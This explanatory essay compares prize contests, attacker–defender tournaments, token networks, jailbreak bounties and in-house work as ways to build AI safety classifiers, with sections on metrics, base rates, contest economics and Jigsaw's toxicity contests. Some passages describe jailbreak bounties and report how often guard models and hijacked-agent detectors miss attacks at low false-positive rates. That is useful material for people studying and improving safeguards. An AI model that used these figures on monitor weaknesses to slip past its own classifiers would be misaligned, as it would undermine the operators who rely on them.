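# Paying the public to build AI safety classifiers: how contests, tournaments and bounties compare with in-house development

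## Safety classifiers and the ways to pay outsiders for them

A safety classifier is a model that labels content as harmful or acceptable, or gives it a risk score. The content can be text, an image, a video or an action that an AI system is about to take. AI companies use classifiers to block dangerous requests, catch attempts to hijack an AI system and stop harmful answers before a user sees them. Online platforms use them to find abusive posts and synthetic media. A company or government that needs a classifier can have its own staff build it. It can also act as a sponsor, setting a task and paying outside entrants through prize contests, tournaments between attackers and defenders, networks that pay in cryptocurrency, or bounties for each failure they find.

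All of these paid routes tie money to a measurement of how well a classifier works, and the usual measurements are easy to misread.

### What a classifier takes in and gives out

A classifier that protects a language model is called a guard model, and it can run at different points. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, describes an input guard, which checks the user's prompt before the main model runs, and an output guard, which checks the answer before it reaches the user. Blocking a prompt at the input avoids running the main model, while an output guard can catch harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts. Some answers look harmless without the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together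 with the request while the main model is still writing. On a platform that hosts posts or videos, there may be no model to guard. The classifier screens uploads, and the platform can remove a flagged upload, add a warning label or send it to a human reviewer.

Most classifiers compute a score and then convert it into a verdict. The guard model in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), for instance, computes the probability that its verdict begins with the word "unsafe", and the software compares that probability with a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more borderline harm but also flags more harmless content. The customary threshold is 0.5, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, found that two widely used guards did best near 0.1.

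Six measures recur throughout the field.

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and it stays close to the worse of the two. The best guard models in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reach about 83 to 85 out of 100 on that paper's held-out tests.
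- AUC is the probability that a random harmful item gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one. Coin flipping gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the threshold.
- Log loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.693. A harmful video rated 99% likely to be harmful adds 0.01 to the sum, and the same video rated 1% adds 4.6, which is why a few confident mistakes can ruin a score.

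*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows how steeply recall can fall when fewer false positives are allowed. One off-the-shelf guard caught 68% of a set of harmful requests when the researchers allowed it to flag 10% of ordinary chatbot conversations. At 2% it caught 45%, at 1% it caught 24%, and at 0.1% it caught none. The set held only 105 requests, so these figures are rough. After further training, one version of the same guard caught 88% at the 1% setting and 60% at the 0.1% setting. An operator can change the threshold for free, but a sponsor has to pay for the work of raising recall at a given false-positive rate.

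For some classifiers, adjusting the threshold gives little control over the trade-off between recall and false positives. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly zero or one. At a 1% false positive rate, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

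### When harm is rare

If a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate screened 1,000,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, it would catch 95 of the harmful messages and wrongly flag 9,999 of the harmless ones. Of its 10,094 flags, 95 (0.94%) would be correct. A reviewer would open about 106 flagged messages for each harmful one, and an automatic filter would block 9,999 harmless messages to stop 95 harmful ones.

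On a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the same classifier catches 950 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 99% and its F1 is 0.97. On the million messages, its F1 is below 0.02. Its recall and false positive rate are the same in both cases, and F1 differs only because the proportion of harmful messages does. A classifier can therefore win a contest with an excellent score and still be unusable as a filter.

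The general formula, with π for the share of harmful items, is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical defence with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack and 8.3% when one in a thousand is. At the lower attack rate, perfect recall would raise precision only to about 9%, while keeping recall at 90% and cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47.4%.

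Axelsson (1999) described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He considered a small computer installation with a million log records a day and perhaps two break-in attempts, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received many more false alarms than that would learn to ignore the system. His frequencies were assumptions, as he acknowledged, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event. Deepfakes may be rarer still. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) allow, in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake.

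Public test sets contain far more harm than that. Of the three that Artificial Analysis used, the one built from real chatbot traffic has about 7% toxic prompts, and another has 200 unsafe prompts out of 450. A test with a realistic share of harm would need millions of labelled items to contain a useful number of harmful ones. But precision and F1 depend on that share, so scores from these test sets apply only to their own mix of harmful and harmless prompts. AUC has a different defect, because it does not change when harm becomes rarer. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on these measures, recommends AUC for comparing models only when the data is roughly balanced.

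*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) recommends measuring recall and the false positive rate, then using them to compute precision for the pool of data at hand, because precision does not carry over from one pool to another as the other two do. That works only if the harmless items are of the same kind in both pools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with a respectable AUC of 0.879. With attacks at 2% of cases and the threshold set to catch 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard. A sponsor who fills a test with easy harmless items will therefore get a misleadingly low false positive rate.

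A classifier with low precision can still be useful, because a flag need not end in a refusal. A classifier that uses little compute can pass whatever it flags to a better one. In the example above, the second classifier would receive 10,094 messages instead of a million. If it too had 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would confirm about 90 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones, for a precision of 47%. In practice the two classifiers often misclassify the same messages, so the gain is smaller. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses such a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues at the company report that its first stage escalated about 5.5% of real traffic and that the whole system refused 0.05%. Even at that rate, a million messages containing 100 harmful ones would produce 500 refusals, of which at most 100 could be correct.

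### Four paid routes and in-house development

The routes differ in what the sponsor receives and in who loses money when an attempt fails.

| Route | Who sets the task | What the sponsor receives | When money is paid | Who bears the cost of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open contest | The sponsor, through its data, scoring rule and hidden test | A classifier, as code or as predictions | Once, after the deadline, to the best few | Entrants who win no prize |
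| Tournament | The sponsor writes the rules; opponents supply the difficulty | Attacks from one side, defended systems from the other | After the rounds, by rank | Losing teams on both sides |
| Token network | The network's operators write the scoring rule; validators apply it | A stream of predictions, or a model | Continuously, according to score | Low-scoring entrants |
| Failure bounty | The sponsor, which names the target and defines a failure | Verified cases in which the target fails | For each accepted case | Searchers who find nothing |
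| In-house development | The sponsor | A classifier, with its data and tests | As salaries and computing bills, whatever the result | The sponsor |

In an open contest, the sponsor publishes labelled examples and a scoring rule, keeps a separate test hidden, and lets anyone submit until a deadline, as Facebook (now Meta) and its partners did in the contest described in Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). Entrants submit either predictions or the program itself, which the organisers can run on data that no entrant has seen. DrivenData's *Problem description* for a contest on literacy exercises, which ranked entries by log loss, required a program. The prize bill is fixed in advance, however many teams enter. DrivenData's *Meta AI Video Similarity Challenge* offered $25,000, $15,000 and $10,000 in each of two tracks, or $100,000 in all. The sponsor also has to pay for data,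 labels and hosting. Because such prizes go by rank, the sponsor owes them even when the best entry is too weak to use, unless the rules set a minimum standard.

A tournament tests defenders' systems against attackers instead of a fixed test. Attackers try to make the systems fail, and defenders fix the failures before the next round. A defender's score therefore depends on how strong the attackers are, yet a high rank earns the same prize whether they were strong or weak. Tournament rules also need a measure of utility, meaning how well the protected system still serves legitimate requests, because a system that refuses every request would resist every attack but be useless.

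Token networks have no deadline and no final winner. Validators send items to the entrants' classifiers, score the answers and direct cryptocurrency to the entrants who score well. An entrant who stops improving earns less while the computing bill stays the same, and also bears the risk that the token loses value. Depending on the network's rules, the sponsor may never receive the classifier itself, only its verdicts, and only for as long as entrants find it worthwhile to supply them.

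With in-house development, the sponsor's staff write the rules, collect or generate the data, train the classifier and choose the threshold, as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes for that company's guard models. The sponsor pays for the staff time spent on every abandoned experiment, but it keeps what the staff learned from the failures. A contest sponsor mostly does not get this knowledge, since losing teams have little reason to write up what did not work.

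A failure bounty pays people to defeat a classifier or guarded model that the sponsor already has. Unlike the other methods, it doesn't buy a classifier. Anthropic, for example, set ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak (an input written to make a model do what its safeguards forbid) that drew detailed answers to all ten. A successful participant provides an example and perhaps a method. The sponsor's staff, or someone else the sponsor pays, must then use it to improve the classifier, which takes new training data, retraining and another check of the false positive rate.

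The two kinds of purchase also provide different information. A contest with a sound hidden test gives an estimate of recall and the false positive rate on that test's mix of examples. A bounty gives a count of failures without the number of attempts, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Ten accepted reports may mean that the classifier is poor or that participants worked hard, and no reports may mean that the classifier is strong or that the reward was too small to attract much effort. Tournaments combine both kinds of purchase, since they pay attackers for finding failures and defenders for building systems that withstand attacks.

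Bounties on jailbreaks also pay for only one kind of mistake, harmful content that the classifier fails to block. The quickest response to each report is to lower the threshold for blocking. Recall rises and reports become rare, but at a million messages a day, each extra percentage point of false positives blocks about 10,000 more harmless messages. Searchers earn nothing for reporting these errors unless the sponsor pays for them too.

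## Prizes: who enters, how hard they work and how different their attempts are

A sponsor who offers a prize gets each entrant's work and a set of separate attempts to choose the best from. Letting more people enter produces more attempts, but it also lowers each entrant's chance of winning, which gives them less reason to work hard. Whether a sponsor should open a contest to everyone or invite a few teams depends on which effect is larger.

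### Effort per entrant

The standard model of effort comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Each of n entrants spends some amount on the contest, in working time or computing bills, and wins the prize V with a probability equal to their share of everyone's spending. An entrant who spends x while the others together spend y expects to gain Vx/(x + y) − x. That gain is largest when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. If all entrants are alike, y = (n − 1)x, and the solution is

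x = V(n − 1)/n².

Two entrants competing for a $100,000 prize would each spend $25,000 on their classifiers, while a hundred would each spend $990. The hundred would spend more in total ($99,000 against $50,000), but each classifier would get only $990 worth of work. With a prize of V and n entrants, each entrant's expected profit is V/n², which is $25,000 with two entrants and $10 with a hundred. If reading the rules and downloading the data adds a cost of c per entrant, about √(V/c) people can enter before the next one would expect to lose money.

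Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, concluded from a model that a sponsor should limit entry. The model covers research that a sponsor cannot buy under an ordinary contract, because the sponsor cannot observe the researchers' work and a court cannot verify the result. A prize fixed in advance avoids both problems, but each researcher works less hard as more researchers enter. In some later models, reviewed in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008), the best number of contestants is as low as two.

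The sponsor must also decide whether to pay one winner or several. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) studied entrants who differ in ability and know only their own. If each extra hour of work is no harder for an entrant than the last, the whole sum should go to first place. If each extra hour is harder than the last, as it might be for someone who competes in the evenings after a day job, several prizes can be better. Moving money from first to second place weakens the incentive for the most able entrants and strengthens it for weaker ones, who are more likely to come second than first (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000, an earlier version of the paper). When the difficulty of extra hours rises steeply, the weaker entrants can add more work than the most able cut.

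That result is about total effort, but a sponsor who will use only the winning classifier wants the best entry. For that purpose, Terwiesch and Xu find a single prize optimal when entrants are equally able and indifferent to risk. Two laboratory experiments favour spreading the money, but both measured total performance, not the best entry. In Freeman and Gelber (2010), *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, people solved the fewest mazes when pay did not depend on performance, more when there was one large prize, and the most when there were several prizes of different sizes. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, compared a single prize with the same sum divided according to each contestant's share of total achievement. Dividing the prize attracted more entrants and raised total achievement. A sponsor who pays the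 top three, as DrivenData did in its video contest, probably attracts more entrants but gives the leaders somewhat less incentive.

### The best of many attempts

Suppose the quality of each attempt is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of ten attempts then has an expected quality of about 1.5, the best of a hundred about 2.5 and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts adds less than the one before.

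Contest entrants' classifiers are unlikely to be independent attempts, because entrants train on the same labelled data, often start from the same published models and read the same public code. The winning models in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, for instance, resembled one another. Suppose each attempt's quality is the sum of a component that all entrants share and one of its own, so that any two attempts have correlation ρ. The shared component is the same for every attempt, so picking the best doesn't improve it. Further attempts help only through the individual component, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ), so the gain from a crowd is multiplied by that factor. At ρ = 0.8 the factor is 0.45, and the best of a thousand attempts is on average slightly worse than the best of ten independent ones.

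| Entrants | Spending per entrant, $100,000 prize | Total spending | Expected best, independent attempts | Expected best, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | $99.90 | $99,900 | 3.24 | 1.45 |

The last two columns hold the quality of a typical attempt fixed, but the second column shows that entrants spend less on each attempt as the field grows. Going from ten entrants to a hundred halves spending per entrant slightly more than three times and raises the expected quality of the best independent attempt by 0.97 standard deviations. The larger field therefore produces a better winner only if each halving of an entrant's budget lowers the expected quality of the entry by less than about 0.3 standard deviations. At ρ = 0.8, the limit is about 0.14.

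The answer also depends on how common exceptional results are. Terwiesch and Xu assume a Gumbel distribution, which produces more of them than a normal distribution does. Under that assumption, every tenfold increase in independent attempts raises the expected best result by about 1.8 standard deviations, however large the field already is. This assumption favours crowds and may not suit classifiers, because recall and AUC cannot exceed 1. Once good entries approach that ceiling, even the figures based on the normal distribution probably overstate what more entrants can add.

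### Tasks that suit a crowd

Terwiesch and Xu classify contest tasks by what determines the quality of an entry. In an expertise-based task, engineers know how to do the work, and quality depends on the entrant's existing knowledge and effort. Adapting an existing guard model to one platform's content rules is close to an expertise-based task. More entrants make it more likely that one of them is exceptional, and open entry is best if expertise varies enough relative to the return on effort.

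In an ideation task, entrants have to guess what the sponsor will like because they cannot measure it beforehand. An example would be a call for new ways to screen the actions of AI systems, with a panel picking the winner. Each entrant adds a different guess, so open entry is best for a sponsor who cares only about the best guess.

In a trial-and-error task, the goal is clear but nobody can predict which version will work, so entrants try many and submit the one that scores highest. Most classifier contests are largely of this kind, since entrants have labelled data and can measure each version before they submit it. Four trials by one team and six by another are worth as much to the sponsor as ten by a single team. The total number of trials is V(n − 1)/(nk), where V is the prize, n is the number of entrants and k is the cost of one trial. Two entrants run half as many trials as the prize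 money could pay for, ten run 90% and a thousand run 99.9%. Open entry never hurts the sponsor in this model, but the first ten entrants provide nearly all of the benefit. If the sponsor also spends $100 on recruiting and supporting each entrant, the best number of entrants for a $100,000 prize is about 32.

Because trials add up in this way, a sponsor can run them all itself. Terwiesch and Xu show that for trial-and-error tasks, a contest beats internal research only if outsiders can run trials more cheaply than the sponsor. For the other two types, a contest with enough entrants can win even when outsiders' costs are higher, because it gives the sponsor expertise or ideas that its staff lack.

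In the model of trial-and-error work, every trial is a draw from the same distribution, but real teams differ in what they think of trying. Contests are most useful where those differences are large, such as in detecting a new kind of synthetic media, or abuse that a classifier can recognise only by combining image, wording and local context. If the task is to retrain a familiar model on more labelled examples, most entrants will try much the same things, and the sponsor's staff could try them too.

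If a sponsor plans to merge several entries into one system, the quality of entries other than the best matters too. Terwiesch and Xu find that when only the average quality counts, open entry is not optimal for any of the three types. As a compromise, they suggest an open first round that demands little work, followed by a second round for a few of the best entrants. In a small contest, the sponsor can also get more effort from equally able entrants by paying the winner in proportion to performance instead of a fixed sum. This advantage fades as more people enter.

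### Evidence from programming contests

Few contests are similar enough to compare, and sponsors rarely vary the number of entrants at random. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) comes close to these conditions with data from TopCoder, a company that runs software contests for clients. TopCoder also held regular competitions in which programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. It divided the several hundred participants into virtual rooms of at most 20. Every room in a division received the same problems, but cash and recognition depended mainly on rank within the room. Rooms differed in size partly because some people who registered did not show up. The paper uses these differences to compare rooms of different sizes that worked on the same problem, adjusting for participants' skill ratings. The data cover 645 problems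 and 9,661 pairings of a room with a problem, from 2001 to 2007.

Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by 4.63 points, compared with a mean of 283. The top score fell by 0.88 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. Individuals put in less effort, but the extra attempts roughly offset the effect on the top score.

The effect of adding rivals depended heavily on the type of problem. About half of the problems belonged to one domain, such as geometry or sorting, and had a standard method of solution. One of these asked how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Other problems combined domains. A question about passing and scoring in basketball drew on geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. Each added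 rival lowered the top score by 5.46 points on single-domain problems but raised it by about 2.2 points on multi-domain problems. Going from 15 entrants to 20 therefore lowers the top score by about 27 points on a single-domain problem and raises it by about 11 on a multi-domain one. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the paper gives no margin of error for the small gain on multi-domain problems.

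Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 individual contestants whom the organisers had randomly assigned to 755 contests. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A sponsor interested only in the winner loses less from a large field than the drop in average effort suggests, because the people most likely to win don't reduce their effort.

This is the best field evidence on the trade-off, and it supports the theory's main prediction that crowds help when the right approach is uncertain. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a classifier contest. Nearly all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people, so we can infer little about a contest with 2,000 entrants. The contest also lasted only 75 minutes, so entrants could vary only how hard they concentrated. Entrants in a contest that lasts months decide how many weekends and how much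 computing to commit, and they may cut back much more sharply when their chances look poor.

### Reputation, learning and jobs

Many people enter contests with little prospect of winning money, although in Tullock's model entrants want only money. Boudreau and colleagues report that only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests offered cash, and that the company's executives saw little difference in performance between contests with and without it. Participants' public ratings served as a mark of status. Firms such as Google and Microsoft sponsored the contests and encouraged some job applicants to obtain a rating.

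Safety contests attract people in the same way. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran one to find flaws in gpt-oss, a language model that OpenAI lets anyone download. It drew more than 600 submissions despite slim odds of winning, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by Durner, one of the prize winners. Organisers often add such rewards on purpose. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a current Kaggle contest for software that controls heating and cooling. Besides a share of $40,000, top teams will receive co-authorship of the paper on the results, a chance to see their software tried in real buildings and an invitation to speak at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

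Non-cash rewards affect the number of entrants and their effort differently. Benefits that people get just by taking part, such as practice with a new kind of data, make entering more worthwhile and so attract more entrants, but give them no reason to work harder. Fame for a high rank works like a larger V and raises effort as well. Both rewards are easier to offer when the contest is public. A company that wants to keep the winning classifier secret from attackers may have to forbid entrants from publishing their methods, and then it must replace part of their reward with cash.

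### The cost of losing work

In the Tullock model with a hundred entrants, the sponsor uses $990 worth of work and discards $98,010 worth. The losers do the discarded work at their own expense, but it still uses skilled time and computing that could have gone elsewhere. If each of 600 submissions took 40 hours, the entrants spent 24,000 hours in total, or about twelve years of full-time work.

The losers' work is not all wasted, because they learn from the attempt and some publish code that others can use. But when attempts are highly correlated, many losing teams unknowingly repeat one another's experiments, which colleagues in one office could avoid. A company may reasonably ignore the time and money that losers spend when it compares a contest with hiring, but a government agency has less justification for doing so because it runs the contest on the public's behalf.

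### Entrants who use AI agents

The TopCoder data end in 2007, long before anyone could produce a contest entry with an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can write, run and revise code with little supervision. The models still indicate how agents would affect contests. An agent reduces the cost of a trial. In the trial-and-error model, entrants then spend the same amount and run more trials, so if trials become ten times cheaper, the sponsor gets ten times as many for the same prize. An agent also reduces the fixed cost of entering. If that cost falls from $1,000 to $10, the number of entrants a $100,000 prize can support rises from ten to a hundred.

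Extra attempts help less if they come from the same few language models, which may lead entrants to similar methods. Suppose that attempts by a hundred people without agents have a correlation of 0.5, and attempts by a thousand people with agents have a correlation of 0.8. The expected best is 1.77 in the smaller field and 1.45 in the larger one. These correlations are illustrative, but a sponsor could estimate the real ones by checking how often different entries misclassify the same items.

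Agents may also weaken some of the non-cash rewards. If an agent did most of the work, an employer can infer less about the programmer from a high rank, and the programmer may learn less from competing.

Contest rules can limit some of the effects of agent-written entries. Goldfeder and colleagues will run entries without network access, cap their running time, scan their code for hard-coded answers and rerun the top seven before announcing the results. These measures restrict what an entry can do but don't stop a team from having an agent write it, though Kaggle's own rules also apply. Only a team's latest valid submission counts, so a team whose agent generates a thousand versions still has one official entry. Without such a limit, submissions that take little effort to produce create more work for the sponsor, who has to evaluate them all. Bounty programmes already have this problem with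 AI-written reports.

The larger change may be that a sponsor can rent the same agents as the entrants. A contest for a trial-and-error task is worthwhile only when outsiders can run trials more cheaply than the sponsor. If trials cost both sides the same, the sponsor does at least as well, in Terwiesch and Xu's model, by spending the prize money on its own trials. Outsiders would then need to contribute something the agents do not, such as unusual data, knowledge of a particular language or community, or an approach that the sponsor's staff would not have asked an agent to try.

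## The scoring rule: how the formula decides what gets built

The prize and the number of entrants determine how much work goes into a contest, while the scoring rule determines what entrants work on. An entrant who tries a change to a classifier keeps it if the score rises and usually drops it otherwise. An AI agent that runs trials overnight does the same, more often. Any quality that the sponsor wants but the rule doesn't score comes about only by luck or because some entrants care about it.

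### Paying for part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of the results. Paying more for a measured task gets more of it done, but takes effort away from the others if they require the same time and energy. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

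Suppose an entrant can spend t hours raising a toxicity classifier's AUC, which the sponsor measures, and u hours making sure that it leaves harmless comments about minorities alone, which the sponsor does not measure. The entrant's personal cost, in dollars, is

t²/2 + u²/2 + tu/2 − 30(t + u).

The last term represents the entrant's interest in the problem, which makes the first hours worth working without pay. The term tu/2 makes an hour on one task more tiring the more hours the entrant has spent on the other. Let a be the amount in dollars that the sponsor pays for each hour's worth of progress on AUC. The entrant works on each task until the burden of another hour equals the pay for it, which gives t + u/2 − 30 = a for the measured task and u + t/2 − 30 = 0 for the unmeasured one. Suppose also that an hour on AUC is worth $20 to the sponsor and an hour on harmless comments is worth $50.

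| Pay per measured hour | Hours on AUC | Hours on harmless comments | Value to the sponsor, before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $1,400 |
| $15 | 40 | 10 | $1,300 |
| $30 | 60 | 0 | $1,200 |

The entrant works 50% more hours at $30 than at $0, but the sponsor gets less value overall. Each extra $15 adds 20 hours of measured work and removes 10 hours of unmeasured work, so raising the pay does harm here whenever an unmeasured hour is worth more than twice as much as a measured one.

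Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is the best contract, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, if every hour on one task is an hour lost to the other and the work is worthless without the unmeasured task. On a fixed wage, the worker will divide the hours as the employer asks, but with any bonus the worker will spend them all on the measured task. The result reverses when work on one task also helps the other. If correcting mislabelled comments both raises AUC and protects harmless comments, paying for a higher AUC also improves that protection somewhat.

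The model has one worker paid in proportion to a measurement. Contest entrants are paid by rank, but their rank depends on the same measurement. A contest can't pay a fixed wage instead, so the sponsor has to measure more of the job or give the unmeasured parts to salaried staff. There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies, which tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure.

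### Jigsaw's first contest and harmless mentions of minorities

Jigsaw, a unit of Google that works on online abuse, has run several Kaggle contests for classifiers of toxic comments. In the 2018 contest, entrants labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for six kinds of toxicity, including threats, obscenity and insults. The contest text in *toxic comments classification*, an entrant's code repository, defines the score as the average AUC across the six labels. The winning entry scored 0.9885, which means that, on average, it ranked a comment that deserved a given label above one that didn't in nearly 99 of 100 random pairs.

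A score like that can hide a systematic mistake if the mistake affects few comments. Overall AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment outranks a random harmless one. Suppose that 1% of harmless comments mention gay people, and that toxic comments outrank these only 43% of the time, against 99% for the rest. Overall AUC is then 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.43 = 0.984. Raising the 43% to 99% would add less than 0.006. If only 0.1% of harmless comments mentioned gay people, it would add less than 0.0006.

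AUC can even reward a classifier for giving harmless comments a high toxicity score. In a set of 1.8 million online comments that Jigsaw published later, human raters judged 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. A classifier that can't tell insults from neutral remarks about homosexuality therefore gets a higher AUC by giving both a high score, although raters judged 72% of these comments harmless.

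The 43% in the example is a real measurement from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). The paper tested two versions of the toxicity model in Perspective, Jigsaw's public service for scoring comments, on 77,000 simple sentences made from templates, half of them toxic, with 50 identity terms. When both the toxic and the harmless sentence in a pair contained the word "homosexual", the first version scored the toxic one higher 98% of the time. When only the harmless sentence contained it, the model did so 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. For "gay" the figure was 57%. In an example from Jigsaw's slides for Data Council, a data engineering conference, a naively trained model gave a harmless sentence about a film festival a toxicity score of 0.82.

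These were Jigsaw's own models, not contest entries. I infer that the 2018 entries had the same flaw because the task was similar and the score gave entrants little reason to avoid it.

### The 2019 formula

For its 2019 contest, Jigsaw kept overall AUC as a quarter of the score and based the rest on three AUCs that Borkan and colleagues had designed to expose this kind of bias. Each of the three uses only some of the comments and has a separate value for every identity group in the formula.

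- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that all mention the group. It is low when the classifier understands such comments badly.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. It is low when the classifier is likely to flag harmless mentions, and the 43% above is a BPSN AUC of 0.43.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not. It is low when the classifier is likely to miss abuse that mentions the group.

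For each of the three, the contest combined the groups' values m₁ to m_N with a power mean,

M = ((m₁^p + … + m_N^p)/N)^(1/p), with p = −5,

and the final score was

¼ × (overall AUC + M(subgroup) + M(BPSN) + M(BNSP)).

With p = 1, M is the ordinary average. As p becomes more negative, M moves towards the lowest value. If nine groups have a value of 0.95 and one has 0.70, the ordinary average is 0.925. (The contest covered nine groups, but ten make the arithmetic simpler.) With p = −5, raising each value to the power −5 gives 1.292 for each of the nine groups and 5.950 for the weak one. Their mean is 1.758, so M is 1.758^(−1/5), or 0.893.

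The power mean lowers the score only from 0.925 to 0.893, but it has a larger effect on which group an entrant has reason to work on next. Under an ordinary average, raising any group's value by 0.05 adds 0.005 to the score. Under the power mean, raising the weak group from 0.70 to 0.75 adds 0.019, while raising a strong one from 0.95 to 1 adds 0.003. An entrant therefore gains about six times as much from the same improvement when it is made for the group that the classifier treats worst.

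When BPSN AUC is low, the remedy is to add harmless training comments that mention the group, or to give more weight to those already there. Jigsaw had added such comments for the later version of Perspective that Borkan and colleagues tested. BPSN AUC on the template sentences rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". On real comments, the gains were mostly in those under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most new data. Scores on longer comments changed much less, so a contest that tested only template sentences would have greatly overstated the improvement.

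More than 3,000 teams entered the 2019 contest, and according to the Data Council slides the winners used BERT, a language model that interprets each word in its context. Such a model can separate "gay" as an insult from "gay" as a description better than older methods could, so entrants would probably have reduced the bias somewhat under the old formula too. Nobody ran the same contest with both formulas, so it is hard to tell how much the new formula helped. The contest data remained useful afterwards, as the company Unitary used it, along with data from two other Jigsaw contests, to train a public set of models called Detoxify (Hanu, *unbiased toxic roberta*).

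The 2019 score still left some bias unpenalised. An AUC falls only when the classifier scores a harmless comment above a toxic one. If harmless comments about a group score higher than other harmless comments but stay below the toxic ones, all three bias AUCs remain high. Borkan and colleagues had proposed two further measures, the average equality gaps, that detect such shifts, but the contest formula used neither. On their template sentences, BPSN AUC for "bisexual" rose from 0.97 to 0.99 between the two versions of Perspective, while the chance that a harmless sentence with that word outscored a random other harmless sentence rose from 85% to 91%. An operator who chose a low threshold would flag more of these sentences by mistake, even though the contest's measure had improved.

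The formula also gave no protection to groups it left out. For instance, raters had labelled comments that mention transgender people, but transgender people were not among the nine groups. The published data contain only 2,499 comments that mention them, about 530 of them toxic. A test set with 5% of the data would hold about 27 of the toxic comments, and an AUC based on so few would vary widely from sample to sample. If the group had been included, a power mean that gives the most weight to the worst-scoring group would have carried that noise into the ranking.

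### What the later Jigsaw contests rewarded

A sponsor can also change what entrants build by keeping a familiar score and changing the data it is calculated on. *Jigsaw Toxic Comment Kaggle*, an entrant's account of a multilingual contest, describes a training set of 223,549 English comments and a test set of 63,812 comments in Turkish, Portuguese, Russian, French, Italian and Spanish. Entrants could do well only with models whose ability to detect toxicity transferred from one language to another, although the scoring formula had no term for language.

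Another contest, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, had entrants rank comments by severity instead of dividing them into toxic and harmless. The score was the average agreement with human annotators. This suits a platform whose moderators want to see the worst comments first. But annotators disagree with each other, which limits the highest possible score to an unknown value below 1. If three people judge every pair of comments and split two to one on 30% of them, the best possible agreement is 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.90. A sponsor who doesn't know this limit can't tell whether an entry at 0.85 is mediocre or close to the best possible.

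Jigsaw's 2025 contest replaced a general notion of toxicity with specific rules. Each test item paired a Reddit comment with a rule, and entrants predicted the probability that the comment broke it. A comment can break one forum's ban on advertising without breaking another's ban on legal advice, so this contest rewarded models that apply a written rule, while the earlier ones rewarded models that learn one fixed idea of offensiveness.

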